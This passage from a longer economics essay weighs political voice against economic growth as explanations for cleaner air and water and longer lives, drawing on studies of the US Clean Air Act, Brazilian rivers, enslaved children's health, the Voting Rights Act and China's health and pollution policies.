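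A more serious difficulty with the ceiling concerns which counties were officially in violation. Chay and Greenstone could not obtain the official list, so they reconstructed it from monitor readings. Cropper, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Geographic Resolution in Environmental Policy*, used the official designations and found that before 1978 the EPA judged whole regions rather than individual counties. If one county broke the limit, every county in that state's part of the region was officially in violation, including some with clean air. This put 2,069 counties, about two-thirds of the total, on the list. A county at 74 micrograms and its neighbour at 76 therefore often had the same legal status.

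Using the official list, Cropper and colleagues find that a violation had no causal effect on particle levels between 1969 and 1976. But when they classify counties by monitor readings, as Chay and Greenstone did, the dirty counties improve more than the clean ones. They conclude that the Act reduced particles and that officials concentrated on the worst places. This supports the main result but weakens the comparison near the ceiling, because that comparison now depends on where officials chose to act instead of on a fixed rule. The evidence is firmer after 1978, when the EPA began to judge counties separately and Congress had tightened the rules for new plants. Between 1975 and 1988, particle levels fell by 6–7 micrograms more in the counties in violation than elsewhere.

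Factory owners had reason to resist the limit on particles. Cropper and colleagues estimate that counties that violated it had about 525,000 fewer jobs in polluting industries over the decade after 1978 than they would otherwise have had. The estimate compares these counties with cleaner ones, so some of the jobs may have moved to the cleaner counties instead of disappearing.

Chay and Greenstone had earlier studied the recession of 1981–82, when factories cut production and particle levels fell. About 2,500 fewer infants died over 1980–82 than if the air had stayed as dirty. On that evidence, pollution from the factories had been killing infants, and the recession protected them as a law had done in 1972, when the economy was expanding.

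### City air before federal law

Indur Goklany, a critic of federal environmental regulation, argued in 1999 that the air in many American cities was already improving before the federal government took over. He also doubted that the federal Act had improved it further. Chay and Greenstone say their results contradict this second claim, and they are probably right, but their data begin in 1969 and so provide little evidence about earlier decades. Some improvement clearly came before the Act took effect, since Cropper and colleagues find that particle levels in the counties on the official list had started to fall before 1972.

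Chicago had a law against smoke by 1881, but early city ordinances were often weak and officials enforced them poorly. St Louis restricted the burning of smoky coal in 1940. Pittsburgh passed a similar law in 1941 but put off most enforcement until after the war. Both cities became visibly cleaner. But in the same period, pipelines brought cheap natural gas to city homes and the railways replaced steam engines with diesel, so the dates alone cannot show how much the ordinances contributed.

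Goklany's evidence therefore counts against giving Congress all the credit, but it counts much less against political voice, because city councils also answered to voters, arguably more directly than Congress did. The switch to gas is the part of his evidence that supports the argument from growth. Families that stopped burning coal because gas was cheap and convenient cleaned their neighbours' air without intending to, and without any need for a vote.

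### What made factories cleaner after 1990

Between 1990 and 2008, American factories' emissions of the most common air pollutants fell by 60%, although their output rose substantially. *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining?* (Shapiro and Walker, 2015) first examines whether emissions fell because factories were making less, making different things, or making the same things more cleanly, and then what caused the change.

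The first step is arithmetic. Total pollution is

Z = X × Σ κₛeₛ

where X is total output, κₛ is the share of product s in that output, and eₛ is the pollution from each dollar's worth of product s. Take an invented economy that in 1990 makes $50 million of furniture, with 1 ton of pollution per million dollars, and $50 million of carbon black (a sooty powder used in tyres), with 9 tons per million. Its emissions are 50 + 450 = 500 tons. By 2008 it makes $78 million of furniture and $52 million of carbon black, but emits only 195 tons.

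| Step | Emissions (tons) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 500 | |
| Output grows by 30%, nothing else changes | 650 | +150 |
| Furniture's share of output rises from 50% to 60% | 546 | −104 |
| Each product becomes cleaner to make | 195 | −351 |

Shapiro and Walker separated the effects of total output, the mix of products and pollution per unit of each product. They used 1,440 product categories, fine enough to distinguish steel wire from cold-rolled steel sheet. Growth in output pushed emissions up, and changes in the mix of products cannot explain why emissions fell. Almost all of the fall came from less pollution per unit of the same product. This is evidence against the theory that America cleaned its air by sending its dirty industries abroad, since that would have changed the mix.

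Factories might have come to make the same products more cleanly because they became more efficient and used less fuel for each ton of steel, because foreign competition closed the dirtiest plants, or because regulations forced them to install filters. To separate these explanations, Shapiro and Walker built a model in which each firm decides how much to spend on avoiding pollution. A firm that had to pay a tax of $100 on every ton of emissions would spend up to $100 to avoid emitting a ton. Shapiro and Walker could therefore use what firms actually spent to work out the tax that would have produced the same behaviour. This tax summarizes hundreds of overlapping federal, state and local rules in a single measure of how strict regulation is. It more than doubled between 1990 and 2008 for every regulated pollutant they studied.

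Shapiro and Walker used their model to estimate what would have happened to emissions if regulation had stayed as it was in 1990 while productivity and trade costs changed as they actually did. In the first version of the study, they attributed 75% or more of the fall in emissions to regulation. In a 2017 revision, they attributed "most" of it to regulation. Productivity made little difference overall. This is surprising because more productive plants emit less per unit of output, so anyone who looked only at individual plants might have concluded that efficiency was cleaning the air.

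The main reason for caution is that Shapiro and Walker infer the implied tax from how firms behaved, rather than observing it directly. Anything else that led firms to spend more on avoiding pollution, such as pressure from customers or fear of lawsuits, could therefore look like stricter regulation. A summary by the American Economic Association also notes that they did not ask whether the regulations were worth their cost. Still, one of their comparisons, involving a gas that the law did not regulate, makes it hard to believe that a general trend towards cleanliness was responsible.

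### Carbon dioxide

From 1990 to 2008, factories' emissions of regulated pollutants fell, but their emissions of carbon dioxide, the main greenhouse gas, stayed about the same. The implied tax on carbon dioxide emissions also stayed about the same.

Factory output rose by a third between 1990 and 2000 while carbon dioxide emissions held steady, so emissions per unit of output fell by about a quarter. Firms could have achieved that purely to save money on fuel. Over the same decade, emissions of the regulated pollutants fell by 35% on average, or about half per unit of output. The comparison is rough, because a filter can remove soot from a chimney fairly cheaply and nothing comparable existed for carbon dioxide. But it suggests that, without a law, firms' self-interest reduced emissions per unit enough to offset growth but not enough to lower the total.

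Across countries, carbon dioxide emissions usually keep rising with income, as IGC reports, while sulphur dioxide emissions eventually fall. In 1995 the economist Kenneth Arrow and colleagues explained this pattern by arguing in the journal *Science* that there is little incentive to correct pollution when it harms the poor, other countries or future generations. A town that cleans up its soot has better air within the year, but a country that cuts its carbon dioxide pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to people abroad and people not yet born, who cannot vote in its elections. Rivers that carry waste across a border raise the same problem on a smaller scale. Torras and Boyce quote the Arrow group's conclusion that growth is "no substitute" for environmental policy.

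Joseph Shapiro told the American Economic Association that governments have found it hard to regulate greenhouse gases because everyone gains from a better climate, so each country finds it easy to wait for the others to act. This is a problem even when everyone affected can vote in their own country, because a Bangladeshi farmer, for example, cannot vote for an American senator.

Carbon dioxide is thus the most useful pollutant for testing the political voice explanation, because the same factories, with the same owners and engineers, emitted it alongside pollutants that fell steeply. The test is imperfect because Americans suffer from climate change too, and some of them have demanded action for decades. They partly got it in 2009, when the EPA formally found that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare. This endangerment finding was the legal basis for limits on emissions from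 new cars and trucks.

### What the EPA changed in 2025–26

The EPA announced in March 2025 that it intended to withdraw the endangerment finding and published a proposal that August, according to the National Law Review (2026). It issued the final decision on 12 February 2026, effective 20 April. EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) also repeals every federal greenhouse-gas standard for vehicles from model year 2012 onwards.

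The agency's reasons mostly concern its legal powers. It argues that Congress wrote this part of the Clean Air Act to deal with pollution that harms people through "local and regional exposure", and that only Congress can decide how to respond to global climate change. The agency also proposed a separate argument disputing the climate science but did not adopt it in the final rule, though it says the Administrator still has concerns about the science behind the 2009 finding.

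The agency also argues that the standards were futile, because even if every vehicle in the United States stopped emitting greenhouse gases, the effect on temperature and sea level would be too small to distinguish from measurement error. Opponents dispute this, but the reasoning matters more here than the numbers. If a hundred farms pollute a lake equally, each farmer can truthfully say that his own waste makes hardly any difference, even though the farms together kill the lake. Shapiro's point about countries that wait for each other applies to any argument of this kind, since nearly every source of greenhouse gases is small compared with the world total.

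The agency states that its decision did not rely on its regulatory impact analysis, which estimates a rule's costs and benefits. Such analyses can matter a great deal for rules on soot and smog. For example, a filter might cost a company $50 million a year and prevent ten deaths. At $10 million per life, the filter is worth twice its cost. If the analysis gives the deaths no dollar value, the regulator's total omits their cost and includes only the $50 million. The filter then looks like a waste of money, even if the text describes the deaths at length.

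According to the law firm Foley & Lardner in *Trump Administration Repeals Endangerment Finding*, the repeal leaves in place the limits on nitrogen oxides and toxic substances from vehicles, the separate fuel-economy standards, and the greenhouse-gas limits for power stations and other fixed sources. Americans therefore kept most of their legal protection against the vehicle exhaust they breathe, and lost a protection whose benefits were spread over the whole world. The political-voice explanation would predict roughly this pattern, but the agency gives a legal reason for the distinction, and one decision cannot show whether the law or political voice mattered more.

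The repeal of the vehicle greenhouse gas standards could help show whether regulation reduced emissions, since removing a rule is in principle as informative as introducing one. If emissions rise where a limit has gone and not where it remains, the limit was holding them down. But if they stay low, that could be because the equipment is already installed, or because cleaner methods have become cheap enough to use anyway. Manufacturers also plan their cars years ahead and may expect the standards to return. In February 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight predicted a challenge in the federal appeals court in Washington and then probably in the Supreme Court (*EPA Repeals Vehicle Greenhouse Gas Standards and the Underlying Endangerment Finding*). Companies have good reason to hedge while the outcome is uncertain. The repeal's effect on health will not be visible in this year's death statistics,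 because the harm from extra carbon dioxide builds up over decades.

A rollback is an even poorer test of political voice, because nobody has lost the right to vote. The administration that repealed the standards had won an election. The agency defended the repeal partly as relief for households that buy cars, and some voters may well prefer a cheaper car. The American studies also did not measure how much public pressure contributed to the rules whose effects they estimate, and China has cut its smog without competitive elections. A better test would compare two repeals, one that brought soot back to voters' own neighborhoods and one that mostly harmed people abroad. If voters soon forced the government to reverse the first but not the second, income or technology could not easily explain the difference.

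## Costs that fall on people without a vote

River pollution provides a better test of political voice than a comparison between soot and carbon dioxide, because soot is much easier to filter. Sewage does the same harm to a village whether or not a county border lies between the village and the pipe. If governments act mainly because affected people can make them, we would expect them to tolerate more sewage where the people downstream vote in another county.

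### When the people downstream stop being the mayor's voters

Brazil is a good place to study pollution that falls on people without a vote because its county borders keep changing. Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, studied its rivers from 1990 to 2007, when the number of counties (their word for Brazil's municipalities) grew from about 4,500 to about 5,800. A county split when some of its districts wanted to leave, both parts approved in a referendum, and the state passed a law. After a split, some people downstream could no longer vote for the mayor who controlled the land upstream, although their income and their distance from the source of pollution had not changed.

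A Brazilian mayor has a lot of influence over a river. The county decides whether people may build near the water without proper drains, and it can fine polluters. In the model that Lipscomb and Mobarak use, he weighs the benefit of letting people pollute at a given point against the harm to his own voters further down. For one unit of pollution released at point x, he counts a harm of

∫ₓᵇ e^(−α(t−x)) f(t) dt

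where b is the place where the river leaves his county, f(t) is the number of people living at each point t, and α is the rate at which the river breaks the pollution down. He ignores everyone beyond b.

Suppose twenty villages stand a kilometre apart downstream of a new settlement, and its sewage loses a tenth of its strength with each kilometre. If sewage at full strength would do one unit of harm to a village, the first village suffers 0.9, the second 0.81, and all twenty together about 7.9. The county then splits five kilometres below the settlement. The total harm is still 7.9, but the upstream mayor now counts only the 3.7 suffered by the first five villages, so he may allow a settlement he would have refused before.

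The model makes four predictions about the pollution in the river.

| Prediction | What Lipscomb and Mobarak found |
|---|---|
| Pollution rises as the river approaches the border where it leaves the county | It rises by 1.5–3% for each kilometre nearer |
| The rise gets steeper close to that border | 1.4% per kilometre at a distance of ten kilometres, 2.0% at one kilometre |
| The rise breaks off at the border, because the next mayor protects his own voters | The trend turns downward, but the evidence is weaker |
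| Pollution rises with the number of borders the river crosses | It rises by about 3% for each additional crossing |

The pollution measure is biochemical oxygen demand, the amount of oxygen a litre of river water uses in five days as its organic matter breaks down. Sewage raises this amount. The data come from 372 pairs of monitoring stations, and the main estimates compare the same station or pair before and after a border moved.

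The evidence for a break at the border is weaker because the stations are not at the borders. In one comparison, the trend changes from a rise of 1.5% per kilometre to a fall of 3.1%. But in some versions of the analysis, especially those that let each station follow its own trend over time, chance could easily produce a difference of this size. The steepening is also uncertain because it is clear only when the researchers assume a particular curve.

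A larger worry is that counties do not split at random. If fast-growing districts are the ones that leave, the water near new borders might have got dirtier anyway. Lipscomb and Mobarak therefore reran their analysis as if each split had happened some years earlier. The rise in pollution towards the exit border disappeared, as it should if the split caused it. The estimate for border crossings stayed at about two-thirds of its size with the true dates, though it was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. They also adjusted for the decision to split, using only the differences in how far the border moved. The effect of an extra crossing then grew to about 5%, while the effect of distance became too uncertain to confirm. Neither main result is therefore strongly supported by both checks.

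Two further findings make fast growth a less likely explanation. Pollution from soil erosion, which a mayor can hardly move, shows no consistent pattern near borders. Budgets per person did not shrink after a split, and the water got worse even though the new counties spent more on investment than others did.

The effect is modest in most places. A new border that halves a typical station's distance to the exit, from six kilometres to three, raises pollution by about 9%. At the average station, that takes pollution from 3.5 to 3.9 milligrams per litre, just under the level of 4 at which the water becomes unfit for recreation.

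Nobody in these counties lost the right to vote. The people downstream elected their own new mayor, and both counties still belonged to the same state, whose governor answered to everyone along the river. The result therefore suggests that affected people need influence over the particular official who makes the decision, and that a vote for someone else is a poor substitute. Taxes may also have mattered, since the upstream mayor stopped receiving them from the people downstream.

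Brazil has tried to reduce the damage with river basin committees, in which upstream and downstream governments negotiate. Pollution rises by 2.1% per kilometre towards the exit border where there is no committee, but by only 0.3% where there is one. This is encouraging, but only 23 stations had a committee, and the difference could be due to chance. Lipscomb and Mobarak also report that the rise disappears where neighbouring mayors belong to the same party, but their published estimates don't seem to support this, because they imply almost the same rise whether or not the parties match.

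### Rivers that cross state and national borders

A 2002 study of international rivers by the economist Hilary Sigman found pollution about 40% higher where rivers leave a country, according to Grant and Langpap (2026), in *Jurisdictional Failures and the Role of Nonprofits in Externality Regulation*. National borders rarely move, so part of that gap may reflect what else people build near them. Sigman (2005), in *Transboundary Spillovers and Decentralization of Environmental Policies*, could compare the same places over time because American states took over enforcement of the Clean Water Act from the federal government at different dates. Water quality was 4% worse downstream of states that had taken over, costing people there about $17 million a year.

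Local control does not appear to make rivers dirtier overall. In *Decentralization and Environmental Quality*, Sigman (2007) examined rivers in 47 countries and found that pollution varied more from place to place in federal countries, but average pollution was no higher in more decentralized countries. If neglect of neighbours were the main effect of local control, pollutants that travel far downstream should have been worse in more decentralized countries. One way to reconcile this with the Brazilian result is that local control takes influence away from people across the border but gives more of it to people near the source. Sigman also mentions research that found no sign of states neglecting their neighbours.

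The most recent American evidence shows that states neglect rivers near where the water flows out of the state. Grant and Langpap find that sites within 50 miles upstream of that point have 3–4% less dissolved oxygen, which fish need, than sites further inland. (Their conclusion gives 5–12%, which does not match the results they report earlier.) State agencies also take about 37–39% fewer formal actions there against factories and sewage plants that break their permits. The enforcement finding is useful because it concerns what officials did, whereas the dirtier water might have had natural causes.

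One remedy for river pollution that crosses a border is the local watershed group, a charity that usually works across the whole river basin. These groups test the water, help farmers fence off streams, lobby agencies and sue polluters. Their effect is hard to measure because they often form where the water is already bad. Grant and Langpap therefore use spending by nearby arts and sports charities as a sign of how readily local people give to good causes in general. They estimate that one more watershed group near a site removes about 8% of the shortfall in oxygen at the border, and that a typical year's growth in the number of groups removes about 3%.

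This method assumes that towns that spend more on arts and sports do not also protect their rivers in some other way. Consistent with this, such spending does not predict cleaner water where there are no watershed groups nearby. Groups on the downstream side of the border seem to help at least as much as those upstream, although those estimates are less precise. People who cannot vote in the upstream state can still organise and sue there, which gives them some political voice. However, the groups remove only part of the gap.

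Provinces in China also neglected water near their borders, which shows that officials can have this incentive without having to win elections.

### Enslaved workers and their children

The villagers in Brazil could still vote and go to court. Enslaved people in the American South could not vote, form a union, or testify in court against their owners. Some states made it a crime to mistreat them, but officials rarely enforced these laws. Yet an owner had a strong financial interest in their health, because he lived off their work and could sell them. Their treatment is therefore a severe test of how well an optimizer's own interest protects people who have no other protection.

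In *A Peculiar Population*, the economic historian Richard Steckel (1986) found that slave owners' self-interest protected some ages far better than others. Enslaved children were extremely poorly nourished, while working adults were "remarkably well fed". Earlier researchers had mostly debated the health of the typical working adult, so they had missed the largest differences.

Height is useful evidence because children who are often hungry or ill grow more slowly. Nobody weighed enslaved babies systematically, but ships that carried slaves between American ports had to keep manifests listing the slaves' ages and heights. Steckel's *Fluctuations in a Dreadful Childhood* uses 28,000 of these manifests. It compares the heights officials recorded at successive ages for children born in the same year, which shows how much each group grew from one year to the next.

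Steckel (1985), in *Estimating Neonatal Mortality Rates from the Heights of Children*, used the heights of young enslaved children to estimate birth weights, and used those to estimate how many babies died soon after birth. His estimate of the average birth weight was about 5.1 pounds. Doctors today class anything under 5.5 pounds as low, so the average enslaved baby would have counted among the low-weight births that Fujiwara studied in Brazil. The estimate also implies that historians had undercounted infant deaths, because plantation records often missed babies who lived only a few days.

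In *Dimensions and Determinants of Early Childhood Health and Mortality Among American Slaves*, Steckel used plantation lists of births and deaths to trace harm to enslaved children's health back to their mothers' work during pregnancy, which was hard all year and hardest during planting, hoeing and harvest. Soon after birth, babies were fed starchy food in unsanitary conditions. The owner made money from a pregnant woman's harvest work that same year, but had to wait many years before her child could work in the fields.

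Rees, Komlos and colleagues (2003), in *Optimal food allocation in a slave economy*, modelled this problem of timing formally. In their model, an owner divides food over a slave's lifetime to maximise his own wealth. Food makes a worker stronger now, and in childhood and adolescence it also determines how strong he can become. The owner's choice depends on the price of food and the value of the work.

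Such an owner can profit by underfeeding children and feeding workers well. Suppose that he can earn 6% a year on his money, and that half of all children die before they are old enough to work. A dollar spent on food for a three-year-old must then add about $5.40 to the value of the work that a surviving child does at twenty, because the dollar would otherwise have grown to $2.69 and only one child in two survives. A dollar spent on food for a field hand needs to add only a little more than a dollar to this year's crop. (The example leaves out that better food also keeps some children alive, and that a living child had a sale price. An owner therefore had more reason to feed children than these figures suggest, but still less than a parent had.)

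On this account, the owner's interest protected people only at the ages when protecting them was profitable. The children's hunger was not counted as a cost, and it could continue while Southern cotton output multiplied. A better manager would not necessarily have treated them better, because a more accurate calculation of profit might have led to the same meagre rations.

Another possible explanation is that owners did not know that heavy work during pregnancy harmed babies, or that starchy gruel was a poor food for infants. If so, they were not maximising their profits, and better medical knowledge would have helped the children even without political voice. The pattern of heights alone cannot show which explanation is right, and both may be partly true. An owner who learned that a week's rest at harvest would save a baby would still have weighed the baby's value to him against the lost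 work.

Historians also dispute the data. The manifests list only people whom somebody chose to transport. If traders picked tall adults to sell but took children as they came, adults would look better nourished compared with children than they were. Komlos and Alecke, in *The Economics of Antebellum Slave Heights Reconsidered*, argue that traders did not select people by height. Even if Komlos and Alecke are wrong, the usual suspicion is that traders preferred tall people, which would not make children look shorter than they were.

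The estimated birth weight is less certain. Steckel infers it from the heights of children who had already lived through months of bad food and infection. If those months stunted them more than his method allows for, they were heavier at birth than 5.1 pounds, and fewer may have died in their first weeks. But the main contrast, between underfed children and well-fed workers, does not depend on the birth weight.

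### State money after the end of literacy tests

After the Civil War, Black men gained the vote, and Black Southerners got new civil rights and more money for schools. From 1890 the Southern states took the vote away, and Black schools lost much of their funding. Cascio and Washington asked in *Valuing the Vote* (2012) whether that funding returned when Black Southerners regained the vote in 1965.

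The Voting Rights Act of 1965 abolished the literacy test in the seven Southern states that still used it. Officials had applied the test mainly according to skin colour, so learning to read did not necessarily help a Black applicant. In these states, the average share of Black adults registered to vote rose from 34% in 1964 to 57% in 1968. According to a summary in NBER's *Valuing the Vote* (2012), fewer than 8% of Black adults in Mississippi were registered just before the Act, and by 1967 more than half were registered in every Southern state. In the four Southern states without a test, the average rose only from 60% to 71%.

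Almost everyone the test had excluded was Black, so abolishing it changed the electorate most in counties with many Black residents. Cascio and Washington use this to add a third comparison to difference-in-differences. Suppose that in the states that lost the test, state aid per head grows by 60% in a county that is 40% Black and by 40% in a county that is 10% Black. In the other Southern states, which had no test, it grows by 50% and 45% in two similar counties. The gap between counties is 20 points in the first group of states and 5 in the second. The 15-point difference is the estimated effect of ending the test for 30 extra points of Black population, or 5 points more growth in aid for every ten.

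That is also the size of the effect they found over the fifteen years or so after the Act. The average county in a state that had used the test received 12.4% more state aid per head as a result. Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015) cites higher figures from the same research, 5.7% for every ten points and 16.4% overall. Before the Act, local governments in the South received nearly 40% of their revenue from the state, so an increase of this size mattered. Voter turnout also rose in the counties that received more money.

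White politicians sent the money, including some who had campaigned for segregation. No Southern state had a Black governor in those years, and very few state legislators were Black, so Black officeholders cannot explain the change. George Wallace, who promised "segregation forever" when he became governor of Alabama in 1963, said at his 1971 inauguration that the state belonged to Black and white people alike. He could see that the electorate had changed whether or not he had changed his mind about race. Politicians responded to new voters before those voters had elected many of their own, as they had in the United States after 1920.

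The vote is the most likely reason the money moved, though no comparison can fully separate it from everything else that changed in the South in the 1960s. School desegregation is the obvious alternative, because nearly three-quarters of state aid to local governments paid for education, and courts were forcing Southern schools to integrate during the same years. But Cascio and Washington get much the same results when they allow desegregation, Black political activism and the redrawing of electoral districts to have had stronger effects in the states that lost their literacy tests. Heavily Black counties had also followed similar trends before 1965 in states with and without the tests.

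At least some of the state money for counties with many Black residents probably reached Black children, rather than all of it going to white schools. In the counties that gained aid, more Black teenagers were enrolled in school and the quality of Black children's education improved.

Most Black Southerners could not vote when they campaigned for the Act. They won it by marching and organising, often at great risk, and by persuading a Congress elected mostly by other people. Protest gave them a political voice before 1965, but for decades it had not been enough to bring them a fair share of state money.

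### Whether the vote also saved infants

Black infant deaths in the South fell steeply in the second half of the 1960s, and new Black voters may have been the reason. Miller's finding that women's votes saved children makes this plausible. Case studies describe better rubbish collection in Black neighbourhoods after the Voting Rights Act, and Edwin Edwards, a governor of Louisiana in the 1970s, credited Black voting power with better water and sewer systems.

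The money that Cascio and Washington track gives less support to this idea. Besides the aid for education, about a tenth went to highways and another tenth to general purposes. Better schooling may help a girl raise healthier children twenty years later, but it can hardly have saved many infants in 1967. Cascio and Washington measure aid, turnout and schooling, so their study does not show whether the vote lowered infant deaths.

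Hospitals desegregated at almost the same time. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited racial discrimination in programmes that received federal money. When Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people, began in 1966, hospitals had to stop segregating patients to receive its payments. A Black baby with pneumonia could then get into a hospital that would previously have turned her away. Food stamps, Medicaid and community health centres also expanded as part of the federal campaign against poverty. Any of these changes could have lowered infant deaths even if no additional Black Southerner had voted.

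Comparing states with and without literacy tests could help separate these causes, because the rule against segregated hospitals applied in all eleven Southern states, while the ban on tests changed the law in only seven. If Black infant deaths fell just as fast in Texas and Tennessee, which had no test, as in Alabama and Mississippi, the vote was probably not the main reason. A faster fall in Alabama and Mississippi would be harder to interpret, since their hospitals may also have been more segregated already. A researcher would need to know when each hospital began to admit Black patients. It would also help to know the causes of death, because clean water prevents diarrhoea but does little for a baby who already has pneumonia and needs a hospital bed.

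Even if access to hospitals explains the whole fall in Black infant deaths, that would not show that economic growth alone caused it. Southern incomes had been rising for decades while many hospitals kept Black patients out, and it took a federal law, passed after years of protest, to open them.

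## China: longer lives and cleaner air without elections

China is a harder case for the political voice explanation than the American South, where representatives elected by other people eventually helped Black Southerners who could not vote. The Communist Party has ruled China since 1949 without competitive national elections. Yet life expectancy rose remarkably fast in its first three decades in power, and the air in Chinese cities has become much cleaner in the past decade or so. If nobody forced the government to make these improvements, political voice is not necessary for every co-benefit.

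### How a poor country lengthened lives

In 1949 life expectancy in China was 35 years, according to *Extending access to essential services against constraints*. The country had only 40,000 doctors for nearly 540 million people (*The political economy of healthcare reform in China*), and most of the doctors worked in cities. Zhang (2022) estimates in *Levels and Trends in Child Mortality in China Between 1950 and 2017* that one baby in five died in its first year and three children in ten died before age five.

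By 1978 life expectancy in China was about 66 years. Reddy, in *Death in China*, gives an average of 52 years for low-income countries in 1980, and India's life expectancy was much closer to that average than to China's. *An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* (2015) describes China's rise between 1950 and 1980 as the fastest sustained increase in life expectancy in documented history.

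The new government began by fighting infectious disease. *Communicable disease control in China* reports that health workers vaccinated more than 512 million people against smallpox between 1950 and 1952, out of a population of about 600 million. China had its last smallpox outbreak in 1960, about twenty years before the disease disappeared worldwide. By 1957 more than two-thirds of counties had a station for preventing epidemics or a centre for controlling a particular disease. The government also trained rural health workers in courses of three to six months, and by 1957 over 200,000 of them were treating wounds, delivering babies and vaccinating children.

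*An exploration of China's mortality decline under Mao* compares changes in child deaths across provinces and finds that rising school enrolment and public health campaigns together are associated with 55–70% of the fall. The researchers call this result exploratory. The data on deaths come from a 1988 survey that asked women about the children they had borne, sometimes decades earlier, and provinces that opened more schools may have improved in other ways too.

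Zhang finds that child deaths fell fastest between 1950 and 1955, and that a higher density of doctors helped lower child mortality through 1964, independently of economic growth. From 1965 to 1980, however, provinces with more doctors had higher child mortality after adjustment for other conditions. That may mean only that governments sent doctors where the most children were dying.

The best-known part of the story, the barefoot doctor programme, came late. From 1969 the government trained more than 1.3 million villagers as part-time health workers, usually for about three months. *The Impact of Early Childhood Access to Community Health Workers* (Liu, 2021) uses numbers from local histories to compare counties that had many barefoot doctors with counties that had few, before and after the programme began. Fewer infants died where there were more barefoot doctors, and mothers breastfed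 for about four months longer. Poor families and mothers with no schooling benefited most. Local governments that strongly supported the programme may also have done other things for children's health, and the estimate includes the effects of the clean-water and vaccination campaigns that barefoot doctors helped to run.

Higher private incomes can't explain much of this improvement in health. Liu notes that rural people's average calorie intake fell below an adequate level soon after 1958 and stayed low for two decades. Yet deaths before the age of five fell from 117 to 70 per thousand births between 1969 and 1978.

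Political voice is also hard to find here. Villagers could not vote the party out or sue it, and they had no independent union. The party made rural health a priority partly because Mao saw the peasants as the origin of his movement. Within ten years of winning the civil war, the party starved the peasants who had helped it win. This counts against the reply, which a defender of the political voice explanation might make, that the party improved their health because any ruler would have feared them. The fall in child deaths therefore looks like a counterexample to the claim that voice is always necessary.

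The barefoot doctor programme gives little support to the argument from growth, because that argument concerns goods that a target leaves out, and Mao's government had included health in its target. The programme's decline after growth sped up also fits the argument poorly. The programme had depended on barefoot doctors who had no voice and were not free to leave their posts. After the economic reforms of 1978, many of them moved to the cities or went back to farming, and in 1985 the government stopped supporting the village insurance funds that had paid for the programme.

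### The famine and Sen's explanation of it

The Great Leap Forward, which began in 1958, was a campaign to raise China's steel and grain output very quickly. Sen (1997), in *Morgenthau Memorial Lecture*, puts the death toll of the famine that followed at between 23 and 30 million. *Global, regional, and national age-sex-specific mortality and life expectancy, 1950–2017* shows that the famine was large enough to interrupt the worldwide decline in child deaths.

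Amartya Sen, an Indian economist and philosopher, argues that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. His reasoning, which he also sets out in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999), is roughly this:

1. A government can easily prevent a famine if it makes a serious effort.
2. Where newspapers can report a famine and opposition parties can blame the government for it, a famine will probably cost the government the next election.
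3. Governments want to stay in power.
4. Therefore, a democratic government with a free press will make the effort.

In China the disastrous policies continued for three years. An article in ThePrint quotes Sen's explanation that there was no parliament open to dissent, no opposition party and no free press to make the government change them. A free press would also have told the leadership what was happening, when local officials had exaggerated their harvests to please their superiors. India suffered famines throughout British rule, the last of them in Bengal four years before independence, but has had no substantial famine as a democracy. Sen (1998) points out in *Insurance Against Famine* that famines have struck modern technocratic dictatorships as well as ancient kingdoms.

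Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003), in *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, objects that the Indian state of Bihar had a famine in 1966–67, when India had elections and a free press. He also says that Sen's argument rests partly on assumptions about what motivates people. Whether Bihar is a counterexample to Sen's claim depends on how many deaths make a famine "substantial". The claim would be much stronger if Sen had set that number in advance.

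A similar problem affects the word "democracy". Crooked Timber's *Sen on famines and democracy* (2005) discusses Zimbabwe under Robert Mugabe. The courts and the police harassed journalists there, but the newspapers would still have reported a famine, and the opposition could win local elections. The article concludes that Zimbabwe was a democracy in the sense that matters for Sen's theory. Other people would disagree. If they waited to see whether Zimbabweans starved before deciding whether the country was a democracy, no famine could count against the theory.

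Premise 2 needs more support than Sen's short statements of it provide. Starving people are usually a minority, often a small and remote one, so a government will lose an election over them only if other voters care. People do seem to care about famines, which are sudden and produce shocking photographs, but they care less reliably about children who die of diarrhoea in ordinary years.

This may explain why India avoided famine while China did better at keeping people alive in normal times. In China, about 300 of every thousand children died before the age of five in 1950, compared with about 117 in 1969. At 20 million births a year, which is fewer than China had in 1969, that drop means roughly 3.7 million fewer child deaths annually. Over about eight years, this would equal the highest of Sen's figures for deaths in the famine. The comparison suggests that a free press and elections protect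 people better against a sudden catastrophe than against a steady loss of life, though it does not excuse the famine, which the government caused and could have stopped. Sen says that people may not badly miss democracy's protection when things are going well.

### Promotion for clean rivers

For decades after 1978 China's leaders judged provincial officials mainly by economic growth, so officials who wanted promotion attracted factories. Then the government began to judge them on pollution as well. In 2013 it told Beijing to cut its yearly average of fine particles, which are small enough to travel deep into the lungs, to about 60 micrograms per cubic metre by 2017. The city's official monitors recorded about 90 in 2013 and 58 in 2017.

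Officials whose careers depend on a number have a reason to falsify it, so a result this close to the target is suspicious. But automatic monitors make falsification harder, and residents could see for themselves that the air was cleaner. A fall in pollution in one city still does not show that the target caused it. Rivers provide a better test because the government had started to count one kind of water pollution several years earlier and left others uncounted.

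The plan for 2006–10 required China to cut its discharges of sulphur dioxide and of organic water pollution, measured by chemical oxygen demand (the oxygen needed to break the pollution down). Provincial leaders who missed their targets risked a black mark on their record or dismissal, and in 2007 the central government announced that results on these two pollutants would outweigh all their other achievements. Provinces could also report upstream neighbours for sending them dirty water.

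Kahn, Li and Zhao (2013), in *Pollution Control Effort at China's River Borders*, tracked water pollution at 499 monitoring stations from 2004 to 2010. They expected the targets to matter most where rivers leave a province, because provincial leaders had neglected the water there. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the published results, *Why does water pollution get worse at political boundaries?* (2015), chemical oxygen demand (COD) averaged 12.6 milligrams per litre at the borders before the reform, about 70% more than inside the provinces. After the reform, it fell by about 2 milligrams per litre more at the borders than elsewhere.

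That difference is weaker evidence of special effort at the borders than it looks, because the border stations started with higher COD. A 40% fall everywhere would have lowered COD by 5 milligrams at the borders and 3 in the interior, giving the same difference of 2 without any special effort. There is also little data from before the reform for checking earlier trends.

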